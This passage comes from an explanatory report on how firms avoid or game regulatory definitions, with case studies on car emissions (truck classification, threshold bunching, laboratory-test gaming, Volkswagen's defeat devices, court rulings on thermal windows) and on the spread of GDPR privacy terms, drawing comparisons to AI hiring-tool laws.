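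Burk admits that regulators will find it hard to predict where such innovation will occur and whether it will do any good. *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a review on the legal blog Written Description, adds that firms might have spent the same resources better elsewhere. Burk proposes that regulators design loopholes deliberately, with a safeguard against trivial substitutions. The review explains that innovation would have to be a firm's cheapest option, followed in order of cost by literal compliance, lobbying and breaking the law. Regulators would therefore need a good idea of what each option costs firms.

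### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A firm sells a product in three markets. Market A has a strict rule, market B a milder one, and market C none. Costs are in millions of dollars, and "lost sales" means the profit the firm loses because customers like the compliant product less.

- Strictest rule everywhere: the firm spends 4 to meet A's rule and loses 3 in sales in each market. The total is 4 + (3 × 3) = 13.
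- Local versions: the firm spends the same 4 but loses 3 in A, 1 in B and nothing in C. It also needs two extra versions at 1.5 each. The total is 4 + (3 + 1 + 0) + (2 × 1.5) = 11.
- Designing out of scope: the firm spends 5 on a redesign that takes the product outside both definitions. There is a 0.1 chance that a court rejects its argument and it pays a penalty of 20. The expected total is 5 + (0.1 × 20) = 7.
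- Minimum compliance: the firm spends 1 on the bare essentials and has a 0.5 chance of a penalty of 30. The expected total is 1 + (0.5 × 30) = 16.

Designing out of scope is therefore cheapest at the start. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Response | Starting figures | Courts reject the avoidance argument half the time | Courts reject it half the time and extra versions cost 3 each | Starting figures, but the chance of a penalty for minimum compliance falls to 0.1 |
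|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | 13 | 13 | **13** | 13 |
| Local versions | 11 | **11** | 14 | 11 |
| Designing out of scope | **7** | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Minimum compliance | 16 | 16 | 16 | **4** |

The redesign is the cheapest option as long as the chance that a court rejects it is below 0.3. At 0.3, its expected cost is 11, the same as for local versions. Firms can misjudge that chance. The review of Burk's article mentions the television service Aereo, which built an elaborate system of antennas to take advantage of a gap in copyright law, and the file-sharing service Grokster, which tried to avoid the liability Napster had faced. Both attempts failed.

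The cost of the redesign matters as much as the legal risk. If that cost rose from 5 to more than 9, local versions would be cheaper even at the original 0.1 risk. A product far from the boundary of the definition could easily need a redesign that expensive. The starting figures are also optimistic because they assume that one redesign works in both A and B. The fixed formula that helps the hiring tool's vendor in Berlin does little for it in Los Angeles or Denver.

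Once avoidance is too risky, the choice between local versions and the strictest rule depends on the cost of an extra version. The two options cost the same when each version costs 2.5. The choice also depends on where the firm makes its sales, as Bradford's first condition suggests. Suppose the firm earns most of its money in A, and selling the strict product would lose it 3 in sales there but only 0.5 in each of B and C. Meeting the strictest rule everywhere then costs 8, while local versions cost at least 10 even if they lose no sales outside A.

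Weak enforcement changes the answer most. Minimum compliance becomes cheaper than the redesign when the chance of a penalty falls below 0.2. At 0.1, minimum compliance costs 4, which is less than the 5 the firm would spend on the redesign even if courts always accepted the avoidance argument. Colorado's sixty-day period for correcting violations has a similar effect to a lower chance of a penalty, because a firm can often wait for a notice and then fix the problem.

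#### What the model leaves out

The model does not include reputation. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says that some companies could split their products but keep one standard to protect a global brand. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Nestlé, which was criticized for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and notes that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark as a sign of quality. If the strict product's reputation halved its lost sales in B and C, meeting the strictest rule everywhere would cost 10, less than the 11 for local versions. The redesign would still be cheaper at 7, unless customers saw it as evasion and the company lost more than 3 in business.

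The calculation also assumes that the odds are known. A vendor planning for Colorado this year had to guess between two proposed standards for "material influence" and could not have reliably estimated the odds of either. Even when a firm knows the odds, an average cost doesn't show whether it can afford the worst outcome. In the table's last column, minimum compliance has a 90% chance of costing 1 and a 10% chance of costing 31, which might bankrupt a small company.

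Finally, the law is fixed in this model, and the firm cannot change it. A firm or its rivals might pay for lobbying instead of a redesign. The definition could also widen after the firm has redesigned its product to avoid the old one. If the firm then had to switch to local versions, it would have spent 16 in total (5 on the redesign and 11 on the versions), more than the 13 it would have cost to meet the strictest rule from the start.

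## What did carmakers do when emissions rules turned on categories and tests?

Carmakers reshaped vehicles to fit the category with the easier target, and adjusted models that narrowly missed a threshold. In Europe, they also improved their results on the official laboratory test much faster than their cars' performance on the road. Economists can measure these responses more closely than they can for most products because carmakers must test their models before selling them and governments publish many of the results.

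### A car that counted as a truck

American fuel economy rules required a higher average from a manufacturer's cars than from its "light trucks", which include minivans and sport-utility vehicles (SUVs). In 2001 the required averages were 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg) for cars and 20.7 for light trucks. DaimlerChrysler built its PT Cruiser on the platform of a small car, the Dodge Neon, but sold it as a truck. CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating* reported that regulators accepted this once the company had flattened the rear floor and made the back seats removable.

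Those two features were enough because of how the law defined a truck. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007) entry, a vehicle could qualify by performing any one of five functions, such as carrying property on an open bed or allowing "expanded use" for cargo. A vehicle met the expanded-use test if its owner could remove seats, with a screwdriver or wrench if necessary, to leave a flat surface running to the back, even if the owner never carried cargo.

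Classifying the Cruiser as a truck helped DaimlerChrysler with both averages. At 27 mpg, it would have slightly lowered the company's car average, but it raised a truck average that included SUVs getting only 15 mpg. A Sierra Club campaigner told CBS that each Cruiser let the company sell one more "giant gas guzzler", which was roughly right. Because the rules average fuel used per mile, one Cruiser offset one SUV at about 17 mpg, while offsetting ten SUVs at 15 mpg took about sixteen Cruisers.

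DaimlerChrysler may not have chosen the features to get the classification, since families may want removable seats anyway. A letter to Saab from NHTSA, the agency that runs the fuel economy programme, is better evidence that makers planned around the definition. Saab had asked NHTSA to confirm that a vehicle "now in the design stage" would qualify as a light truck, and had described two possible designs, each of which could turn the rear seat space into a load floor.

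The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still treated the Cruiser as a car under its pollution rules, although another federal agency classified it as a truck. Other makers also sold vehicles with car frames as trucks, including the Subaru Forester and the Honda CR-V. Most Chevrolet Suburbans and all Ford Excursions were just heavy enough to be exempt from the fuel standards altogether.

In 2006 NHTSA issued rules that would end the Cruiser's truck status by 2011 (Mayne, *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*, 2006). The U.S. Department of Energy listed the models likely to move from truck to car, which made up about 6% of sales in the 2008 model year. Two-wheel-drive SUVs of up to 6,000 pounds became cars, but the four-wheel-drive versions stayed trucks. A carmaker could therefore regain the easier truck target by selling more vehicles with four-wheel drive.

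The 2006 rules also replaced the single truck average with targets that depended on footprint. In 2011, a Suzuki Grand Vitara with a footprint of 40.1 square feet would have to reach 28.6 mpg, while a Chevrolet Silverado pickup with a footprint of 72.4 square feet would have to reach only 21.8. On average, each extra square foot between those sizes lowered the target by about 0.2 mpg. NHTSA had closed one loophole but had also given makers a reason to build larger trucks. A 2012 study cited by Ito and Sallee used engineering estimates of design costs to predict that makers would respond to tighter standards largely by enlarging footprints.

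The legal definition of a truck is still changing. In December 2025, NHTSA proposed to "substantially recalibrate" the programme in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, supported much of the proposal. But in its *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026), it asked for changes to the proposed truck definition and called extra time to adapt "an acute need". Companies that have designed vehicles around a definition have a stake in keeping it, even when they dislike the rest of the law.

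### Cars just inside the line

The Cruiser is a single case. To find out how often firms aim for a favourable category, economists look for bunching at notches.

*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) studies the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which manufacturers pay on each car with low fuel economy. Light trucks are exempt. A car rated at 22.5 mpg is not taxed. Below that, the tax rises in steps from $1,000 at 22.4 mpg to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. The table shows what a manufacturer gains from an improvement of 0.1 mpg at different points on the schedule. The fuel savings assume that each car travels 150,000 miles.

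| Improvement in rating | Tax saved per car | Fuel saved | Tax saved per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 to 22.5 mpg | $1,000 | 30 gallons | $34 |
| 21.9 to 22.0 mpg | $0 | 31 gallons | $0 |
| 14.4 to 14.5 mpg | $900 | 72 gallons | $13 |

If makers ignored the tax, about as many models would have a rating just above each step as just below it. Sallee and Slemrod counted the models at each rating and found a statistically significant excess on the lower-tax side. The pattern held up in tests for causes other than the tax. Models with higher sales were also more likely to be on the lower-tax side, as the theory predicts. Moving a model from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg saves $10 million in tax if it sells 10,000 cars but only $200,000 if it sells 200, while the engineering may cost about the same.

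In March 2007 Canada introduced a notched system of taxes and rebates, apparently to manufacturers' surprise, so their cars can be compared before and after the change. Buyers received $2,000 for a car that used 5.5 litres per 100 kilometres and $1,500 for one that used 5.6 litres. Manufacturers had already designed and tested their 2007 models but could still alter the 2008 and 2009 ones. Sallee and Slemrod found that manufacturers modified vehicles close to the notches.

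Carmakers responded even when the only reward was a better number on the fuel economy label. American labels show whole numbers, so a highway rating of 29.49 appears as 29 and 29.50 appears as 30. Sallee and Slemrod also found bunching at these rounding points.

The Gas Guzzler Tax affects a small part of the market. In 2008 it applied to 77 of 1,248 combinations of engine and transmission, mostly in expensive, high-performance cars, and raised about $172 million. Sallee and Slemrod conclude that the small adjustments carmakers made around the tax's thresholds did more harm than good, because they spent money on changes that saved little fuel.

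Japan's fuel economy rules also cover ordinary cars, with lower targets for heavier weight classes. A maker that can't meet the target for one class can add just enough weight to move the car into the next. Ito and Sallee compared the number of cars at each weight with the smooth distribution expected without the thresholds. The surplus at each threshold shows how many cars makers had made heavier to reach it, and the shortage at lighter weights helps show how much weight they had added.

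Ito and Sallee estimated in a 2014 working paper that carmakers had increased the weight of 10% of Japanese vehicles, by 110 kilograms on average. The added weight works against the purpose of the rules, since heavier cars burn more fuel. It also makes cars more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at around $1 billion a year. The evidence for bunching is much firmer than the cost figure, which they call a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that depends on the value assigned to a life. Their 2018 article keeps the main conclusion, that cars became heavier in response to the rules.

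The weight classes also had a benefit. In 2009 Japan began to subsidise individual models that beat the target for their weight, and makers could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight or both. Ito and Sallee used these choices to estimate what each kind of change cost and then simulate other policies. Without credit trading, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a single target for every car, although the extra weight cancelled part of the gain. As their theory predicted, it was still an imperfect substitute for trading.

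### Better in the laboratory than on the road

European carmakers could lower their official fuel consumption figures without changing the cars they sold. Laboratories measured fuel consumption by running a car on a treadmill through a fixed series of speeds. The carmakers paid the firms that ran the tests, and the rules didn't expressly forbid submitting a modified car. Carmakers removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres.

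Reynaert and Sallee (2019) measured the effect in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* using records from a Dutch fuel-card company. The records cover 66 million fuel purchases by more than 250,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. Drivers entered their odometer reading each time they filled up, so Reynaert and Sallee could calculate each car's real fuel consumption and compare it with the official rating.

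The gap between rated and on-road fuel consumption was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. For 2014 models it averaged more than 50%, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would use more than 6 on the road. About 65% of the apparent improvement since the policies began was false. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the difference between apparent and actual emissions cuts across Europe was worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, at $40 per ton of carbon.

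They attribute the growing gap to gaming mainly because of its timing. Fuel labels had used the same laboratory test for about a decade without much of a gap. In 2007 the EU announced a standard that no manufacturer then met. If manufacturers had changed nothing, they would have paid an average of 1,250 euros per car in fines. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands linked car taxes to the ratings between 2008 and 2010. The gap then widened by similar amounts for all manufacturers.

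Most drivers in the sample had company cars and did not pay for fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. This would widen the gap in every year, but it would explain the increase only if their driving also became steadily less economical. Some of the increase may not come from carmakers exploiting the test, because a fixed extra load such as air conditioning uses a larger share of the fuel as cars become more efficient. That effect is probably too small to produce a gap of over 50%.

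Gaming misleads buyers, but Reynaert and Sallee found that it can still benefit them overall. Without a fuel standard, a false rating harms buyers because they choose the wrong car and the maker can charge more for it. Under a strict standard, an honest maker has to steer customers towards efficient models that they like less. Gaming reduces the need to do this and keeps prices lower. In simulations of the European market, buyers gained about ten times as much from lower prices as they lost from choosing with bad information. The version published in 2021 reports the same result over a wide range of assumptions.

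The simulations assume that an honest firm complies only by changing which models it sells, so they may overstate how much honesty hurts a firm that could improve its engines cheaply. They also count only the buyers' gains and losses, leaving out people harmed by the additional emissions. Reynaert and Sallee do not argue that gaming is good for society, except where the rule was too strict. A strict standard also made gaming more tempting in their simulations, roughly tripling what a single firm gained by gaming while its rivals stayed honest.

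### Two nearly identical bans on defeat devices

Pollution rules limit nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and that diesel engines produce in quantity. A car can pass the laboratory test and then exceed those limits on the road if its software turns down the pollution controls. The US and the EU both ban "defeat devices" that do this. Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) compared the two bans in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, a briefing for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. They found that the wording was nearly identical but that the two jurisdictions enforced it differently.

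| | United States | European Union, as of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a defeat device? | A design feature that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and makes emission controls less effective in normal use | The same, in almost the same words |
| Exception for protection | Where needed to protect "the vehicle against damage or accident" | Where needed to protect "the engine against damage or accident" and for safe operation |
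| Disclosure | The maker must list every such feature, justify it and explain why it is not a defeat device | No explicit procedure for disclosing a device or claiming an exception |
| Who judges the exception? | The EPA, which can refuse to certify the car | No named authority and no criteria |
| Penalties | Up to $37,500 per vehicle | Left to each member state |

#### Volkswagen's switch

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to tell whether the car was in a laboratory. During a test, it ran the pollution controls properly. Otherwise it switched to a mode with much higher emissions. About 500,000 American cars had the software, and Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.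 Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case* puts the cost to the company at more than $30 billion.

Volkswagen admitted using defeat devices in the first group of American cars but took a different position in Europe. Two of its representatives told a British parliamentary committee that EU law neither required carmakers to declare software nor forbade a car to recognise a test. They also argued that exhaust gas recirculation was not part of the "emission control system" in cars built to the Euro 5 standard. Recirculation reduces NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature. It was the main way those cars controlled NOx, and on Volkswagen's reading the ban on defeat devices would not have applied to it.

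#### Thermal windows

Recirculating exhaust makes combustion less efficient, which raises fuel consumption and soot, and manufacturers argue that at low temperatures it leaves deposits that can block valves. Many therefore programmed their cars to recirculate less exhaust when the air temperature was outside a set range, called a thermal window.

After the Volkswagen scandal, other carmakers had to explain high readings. A BMW tested by a Swiss university for a German television network emitted 154 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the official test and 428 when the testers repeated the cycle on the road with a warm engine. BMW attributed the result partly to outside temperatures of around 10°C. Renault told the French government that it limited recirculation below 17°C and above 35°C. BMW, Renault and Daimler all relied at least partly on the exception for protecting the engine.

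Muncrief and colleagues were unconvinced. They pointed out that coolant or exhaust temperature indicates an engine's state better than outside temperature does. The windows were also narrow for the European climate, since the average temperature in Paris is below 17°C about 83% of the time.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected most of these arguments in two rulings. In December 2020 it held that recirculation is part of the emission control system, contrary to Volkswagen's argument. It also held that the engine exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage, so preventing gradual clogging or ageing does not qualify.

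In July 2022 the CJEU considered a Volkswagen van whose emissions controls worked fully only between 15°C and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Volkswagen had set these limits in a 2017 software update. The dealer who sold the van argued that every maker of Euro 5 diesels used similar limits and that the German regulator had found these permissible. *GSMB Invest* (2022) nevertheless classed the software as a defeat device, because colder weather and higher roads are normal in the EU. The exception for protecting engines cannot justify a device that operates for most of the year, since the exception would then apply more often than the ban. Makers can rely on the exception only to prevent an immediate danger that no other technical solution could have avoided when regulators approved the car.

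Volkswagen still claimed that the ruling supported its position and said that its windows began at 10°C, according to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022). A German environmental group later won a case against the regulator's approval of a Volkswagen update, and the ruling could affect up to ten million cars, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Dieselgate scandal catches up with carmakers as VW loses "groundbreaking" lawsuit*. In March 2023 the EU court ruled that owners can claim compensation for an unlawful device without proving intent, as DW reported in *ECJ expands compensation rights for 'dieselgate' car owners* (2023).

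The stricter reading brought far more cars under suspicion. The ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from diesel cars in Europe* reanalysed existing emissions tests and set two thresholds. Emissions above the lower one were "suspicious", meaning a prohibited device was likely, and emissions above the higher one were "extreme", meaning one was almost certainly present. More than 200 models exceeded the lower threshold and more than 150 the higher. Of 1,400 tests that government authorities ran under controlled conditions, about 42% gave extreme results.

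For these counts, the ICCT inferred the presence of a device from high emissions, which can have other causes. The counts are not legal findings. The ICCT has more direct evidence for a smaller group of 66 models, whose known software settings are prohibited under the court's reading, according to the FIA Foundation's *True data supports revelation that 13 million vehicles on Europe's roads*. In 48 of these models, the settings altered or switched off the controls in cold weather.

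#### The same sentence in England

In July 2026 the English High Court gave the EU definition, which still governed the cars in dispute, a much narrower meaning. About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars had sued a range of manufacturers, and the trial examined about 40 alleged devices in 20 sample vehicles. According to Cockerill (2026) in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, the owners' reading would make a device illegal even if it cut recirculation by only a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10°C, and almost every Euro 5 or Euro 6 car would contain an illegal device. Cockerill also wrote that some manufacturers' arguments came close to giving them "carte blanche" as long as the car passed the test.

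According to the summary in the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the judge held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better when it does. The owners therefore had to show more than that the controls were weaker outside the test, and an ordinary thermal window is lawful. The court upheld the claims only for a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars, which the company had removed in a 2015 update, and a fuel injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars.

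English courts no longer have to follow EU rulings made after Brexit. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) explains that the judge declined to follow the 2022 EU ruling because it rested on flawed reasoning and a factual error by the Austrian court that referred the case. Under a broader definition, the judge would have found more defeat devices, including some in every lead manufacturer's cars, but most of the allegations would still have failed. Even under that definition, the judge would have counted only commonly encountered conditions as normal driving.

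Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for the owners, calls the result a "significant divergence" from much of Europe. The judge refused permission to appeal in October (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026), but the owners can still ask the Court of Appeal. For now, a thermal window can be illegal in France but lawful in England, even though the legal wording is the same.

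#### Cheating and using an exception

Volkswagen's switch and the thermal windows both raised emissions outside the test, but they were different responses to the definition. Volkswagen's software recognised the test, and the company did not make the disclosure that American law required. The ban covered this software on any serious reading, and even Cockerill, who adopted the narrow definition, wrote that the device was "plainly" prohibited. None of the owners in the English case alleged that their cars contained the same device.

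Carmakers that used thermal windows were relying on an exception in the text, and regulators sometimes agreed with them. Makers had to tell the approval authority how recirculation worked at low temperatures, but the authority did not publish the information. Whether the windows count as avoision depends on whether they kept to the letter of the law, and the courts disagree about that. A firm that relied on the exception in 2010 had a defensible legal position, even if its engineering reasons were weak, and could not know that the EU's highest court would reject that position a decade later.

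### What carries over to software

Economists could measure bunching among cars because laboratories measure every model's weight and fuel rating in the same way. The hiring tool has no such number for the features that decide whether most of the laws cover it. Nobody records on a common scale how much a score "materially influences" a recruiter, so researchers could not plot a thousand hiring tools and look for a spike just below Colorado's threshold.

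Some AI laws do set numerical thresholds, such as California's for revenue and staff. The evidence on whether firms stay small to avoid a rule is mixed. Ito and Sallee cite research finding that livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit in federal rules. A study of the Clean Air Act found that firms moved to less regulated counties but found no sign that they manipulated their size.

Cars also need type approval, which means a regulator or its agent must approve each model before it goes on sale. Neither California nor Colorado requires this for automated decision tools. A vendor decides for itself whether its product meets the definition, and a regulator may review that decision only after a complaint. The EU's AI Act is closer to the American emissions rules, because a vendor that claims an exemption for a listed system has to register it. The thermal windows suggest that registration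 will achieve little unless an official also checks whether the claim is justified, since European approval authorities received information about low-temperature recirculation and approved the cars anyway.

The defeat-device cases are the closest match to AI law, since they concern software and a loosely worded exception. Lawmakers wrote the EU exception in 2007, manufacturers across the industry relied on similar readings of it, and the CJEU first ruled on it in 2020. Colorado's exemption for tools that merely organise information for human review could follow the same course, though this is only a prediction. If many vendors adopt the same generous reading and regulators don't object, each can later point to the others as proof that the reading was normal, as the Austrian dealer did.

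Carmakers can change software faster than physical parts. Mercedes removed a device with a free software update, and Volkswagen introduced its thermal window the same way. An AI vendor could change its product to fall outside a legal definition within weeks, and reverse the change just as quickly if a court disagreed. The change would also be easier to lose track of. Before the English trial, experts had to restore the sample cars' original software to learn how they had behaved when new. Colorado requires developers to keep records for at least three years, which may be too short if its courts take as long as Europe's did.

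Buyers have little reason to complain if gaming a rule lowers a product's price, and this may also apply to hiring software, which employers buy. The harm would fall on job applicants, as it falls on people who breathe car exhaust. But outsiders can test a car's emissions on the road, as the Swiss university did for a television programme. An applicant who suspects that nobody read the application usually sees only the rejection, and the employer holds the record of what the recruiter opened.

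## Do firms apply the strictest rule everywhere, or a different one in each place?

Firms usually vary what they promise customers, what they show them and which features they switch on according to where the customers live. They are more likely to keep a single standard when a rule affects a part of the product that all customers share, though some instead withhold the product from the market with the strict rule. Most of the measurements come from privacy law, although the idea that firms follow the strictest law everywhere began with California's rules for cars.

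### The California effect in cars

The federal Clean Air Act lets California set its own emission standards for new vehicles if the EPA grants it a waiver. Other states may adopt California's standards but may not write their own, so carmakers face at most two standards in the United States. In *Trading up*, Vogel (1995) called the spread of strict rules from a market like California the "California effect".

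Vogel argued that firms selling in strict markets had a reason to lobby for similar rules elsewhere. Later writers often treat the California effect as a decision about production, in which carmakers build every car to California's standard because making two kinds would cost more. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects*, a 2022 law review article, that Vogel did not claim this. For many years, carmakers sold some models in two versions, one for California and a "49-state" version for the rest of the country.

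Research on how car emission standards spread between countries also points to legislation. In *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, Saikawa (2013) analysed when 129 countries adopted such standards over about twenty years and concluded that governments did so to keep their industries competitive abroad, under pressure from importing countries. Drivers in the exporting countries then got cleaner cars because their own laws required them.

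California has had less influence on environmental policy in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, compared what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". Their measure covers much more than cars, so the state may still have led on vehicle emissions. But the result is reason to doubt that California's rules on other subjects, such as automated decisions, will spread on their own.

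#### California's authority in 2026

California's power to set car standards now depends partly on whether a waiver counts as a "rule". The Congressional Review Act lets the Senate repeal a federal regulation by a simple majority, while most legislation needs sixty votes. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four of California's waivers, one of them from 2009, covering cars, trucks and lawn-and-garden equipment. It argued that earlier administrations should have submitted them. California sued, arguing that the act doesn't cover waivers because they aren't regulations.

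On 2 September, federal judge Beryl Howell sided with California and issued a preliminary injunction, as Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. Howell accused the EPA of "gamesmanship" for relabelling the waivers as rules while ignoring the other consequences of that label. On 4 November, senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the decision. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the repeal, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*.

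California has therefore kept the four waivers for now, but in 2025 Congress withdrew the state's authority for its most ambitious rule, a ban on new petrol cars from 2035. California's challenge to that decision is still pending. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's standards, whereas Vogel's theory predicts that firms will press for the strict rule to spread. A carmaker that can't tell whether California's standard will survive also has less reason to design its whole range around it.

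### What websites promise their users

Online services looked like better candidates than cars for a single strict standard, since one website can serve the whole world. When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, several of the largest companies seemed to confirm the theory. Microsoft said it would give its consumer customers worldwide the regulation's main rights, including the rights to see, correct and delete their data. Google and Facebook introduced new privacy policies for users everywhere.

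Most Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary, and the GDPR covers companies established in the EU even when their users live elsewhere. Shortly before the regulation took effect, Facebook decided to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to terms with its American parent. The company said these users would get the same privacy protections, but they would no longer be able to rely on European law to enforce them.

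Frankenreiter distinguishes between reasons a firm might extend a strict rule beyond the places that require it. In a "cost-based" California effect, the firm extends the rule because treating customers differently by location would cost more. A firm may also want to attract people who care about privacy, or to persuade politicians elsewhere that they don't need to legislate. If a firm can cheaply treat customers differently, it can take back a voluntary promise once the promise becomes expensive. In April 2018, for example, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase personal data. By January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

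#### Frankenreiter's test

To find out how many firms had followed Google and Facebook, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites about once a week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU. The other 336 were for German or British users. The GDPR could affect websites anywhere, so no group of sites could serve as a clean control, and Frankenreiter compared the changes around May 2018 with those in other months, and the American sites with the European ones.

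Between April and July 2018, about half of the American sites rewrote at least 10% of their policies, compared with 5.6% between November and February. But 37% added no new text, and only 18% rewrote as much as Google and Facebook did. The average American policy grew by 17%, from 3,405 to 3,973 words, while the average policy on the European sites grew by 60%.

Longer policies don't necessarily give Americans more rights. Frankenreiter therefore had 246 policies coded by hand for nine GDPR requirements, such as a right to erasure. For American sites, the coders recorded promises to Europeans and to Americans separately. The table shows how many policies met more than half of the requirements in October 2018.

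| Policies and users | Met more than half of the requirements |
|---|---|
| European sites, European users | 73 of 96 (76%) |
| American sites, European users | 52 of 150 (35%) |
| American sites, American users | 10 of 150 (7%) |

Of the 52 American sites that largely met the GDPR's requirements for Europeans, only 10 also did so for Americans, assuming no site promised Americans more than Europeans. The rest used simple ways to treat the two groups differently. Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. Facebook's WhatsApp posted a new policy on its German site but kept its American policy unchanged from August 2016 to January 2020. Pinterest's American policy listed rights to access, correct and delete data, but gave them only to users in the European Economic Area.

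Frankenreiter found that, among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, larger ones were more likely to make the same promises to Americans and Europeans. The estimated probability for an online shop was about 24% with 22 million visits a month and 40% with 113 million. If sites made equal promises to avoid the cost of separating users, larger ones should be less likely to do so, because they can spread the fixed cost of separate systems over more users. The share of visitors from the EU should also matter under this theory, but it made no significant difference.

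Dating and adult sites were the most likely to treat everyone alike, with an estimated probability of about 81% for a site with 22 million visits. Their users have obvious reasons to want privacy, so Frankenreiter suspects that customer demand explains more of this than cost does. Large companies may also have wanted to discourage American legislators from acting. The evidence for these motives is thin because it comes from differences among only 70 sites.

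#### Evidence that the rules did spread

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They also coded privacy policies by hand, and found that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same policy on their American and European websites. They think this is because of the cost of running different standards inside one firm. According to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers, the sample had 177 firms, and having an office in the EU was the best predictor of whether a firm offered Americans GDPR-style terms. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the regulation seriously.

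The 75% figure contradicts Frankenreiter's results less directly than it seems to, because one policy can give different users different rights. Pinterest, for example, showed everybody the same policy. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 American sites gave Europeans no advantage, but most of those sites can't have promised much to anybody, since so few gave Americans even half of the required items. Counting identical policies therefore overstates how many firms extended European protection to users elsewhere.

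Frankenreiter found that 44 of the 150 sites had improved the protections they promised American users by October 2018, while ten had reduced them. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that firms were more willing to extend terms to Americans when those terms cost less to honour. This fits the cost theory, but it would also fit a firm that wanted a good reputation at the lowest price. None of these researchers could see what firms did with the data, although the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that companies quietly gave Americans the rights they had reserved for Europeans.

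Some firms also varied what visitors saw by location. In 2018 the *Washington Post* sold European readers, but not Americans, a subscription without tracking, and Netflix let European users turn off targeted advertising through their cookie settings. *Forbes*, however, treated visitors the same everywhere. Several American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect.

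#### California's opt-out link

Since January 2020, California's privacy law has required businesses that sell personal information to offer Californians a link for opting out of the sale. The law lets a business leave the link off its general homepage if it runs a separate homepage for Californians and takes reasonable steps to send them there. Some sites check the visitor's internet address and show the link only to Californians, while others show it to everyone.

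Frankenreiter's results cast doubt on many commentators' expectation that California's law would change practice across the country because firms would find it too expensive to treat one state differently. But Frankenreiter notes that a firm may find it harder to tell which state a visitor is in than which country. Amazon already had separate sites for Germany and Britain when the GDPR arrived, but few companies have a separate site for California. An internet address can also place a visitor near the Nevada border in the wrong state. Microsoft chose the simpler course and said in November 2019 that it would honour the law's core rights throughout the United States.

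### What websites did with their code

A privacy policy is easy to vary by country, but some of the software behind a website serves every visitor. When a page loads, it usually contacts other companies' servers for advertisements, videos or visitor statistics, and those companies may collect data about the visitor. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) counted these contacts on 110,706 websites roughly every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018, and sorted the websites by where their owners and audiences were.

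The GDPR applies if either a website's owner or its audience is in the EU. The last row of the table, which includes 62% of the websites, therefore shows what happened where the law did not apply. The figures are estimated changes immediately after 25 May 2018, adjusted for existing trends.

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
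|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Peukert and colleagues regard the fall in the last row as a sign of a Brussels effect. The fall was small. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% cut removed about a third of one domain per site. It was also brief, and by November 2018 the sites beyond the GDPR's reach were contacting far more outside domains than just before the law took effect. Their use of cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a returning visitor, also recovered until October. The drop in cookies lasted on sites where the GDPR applied.

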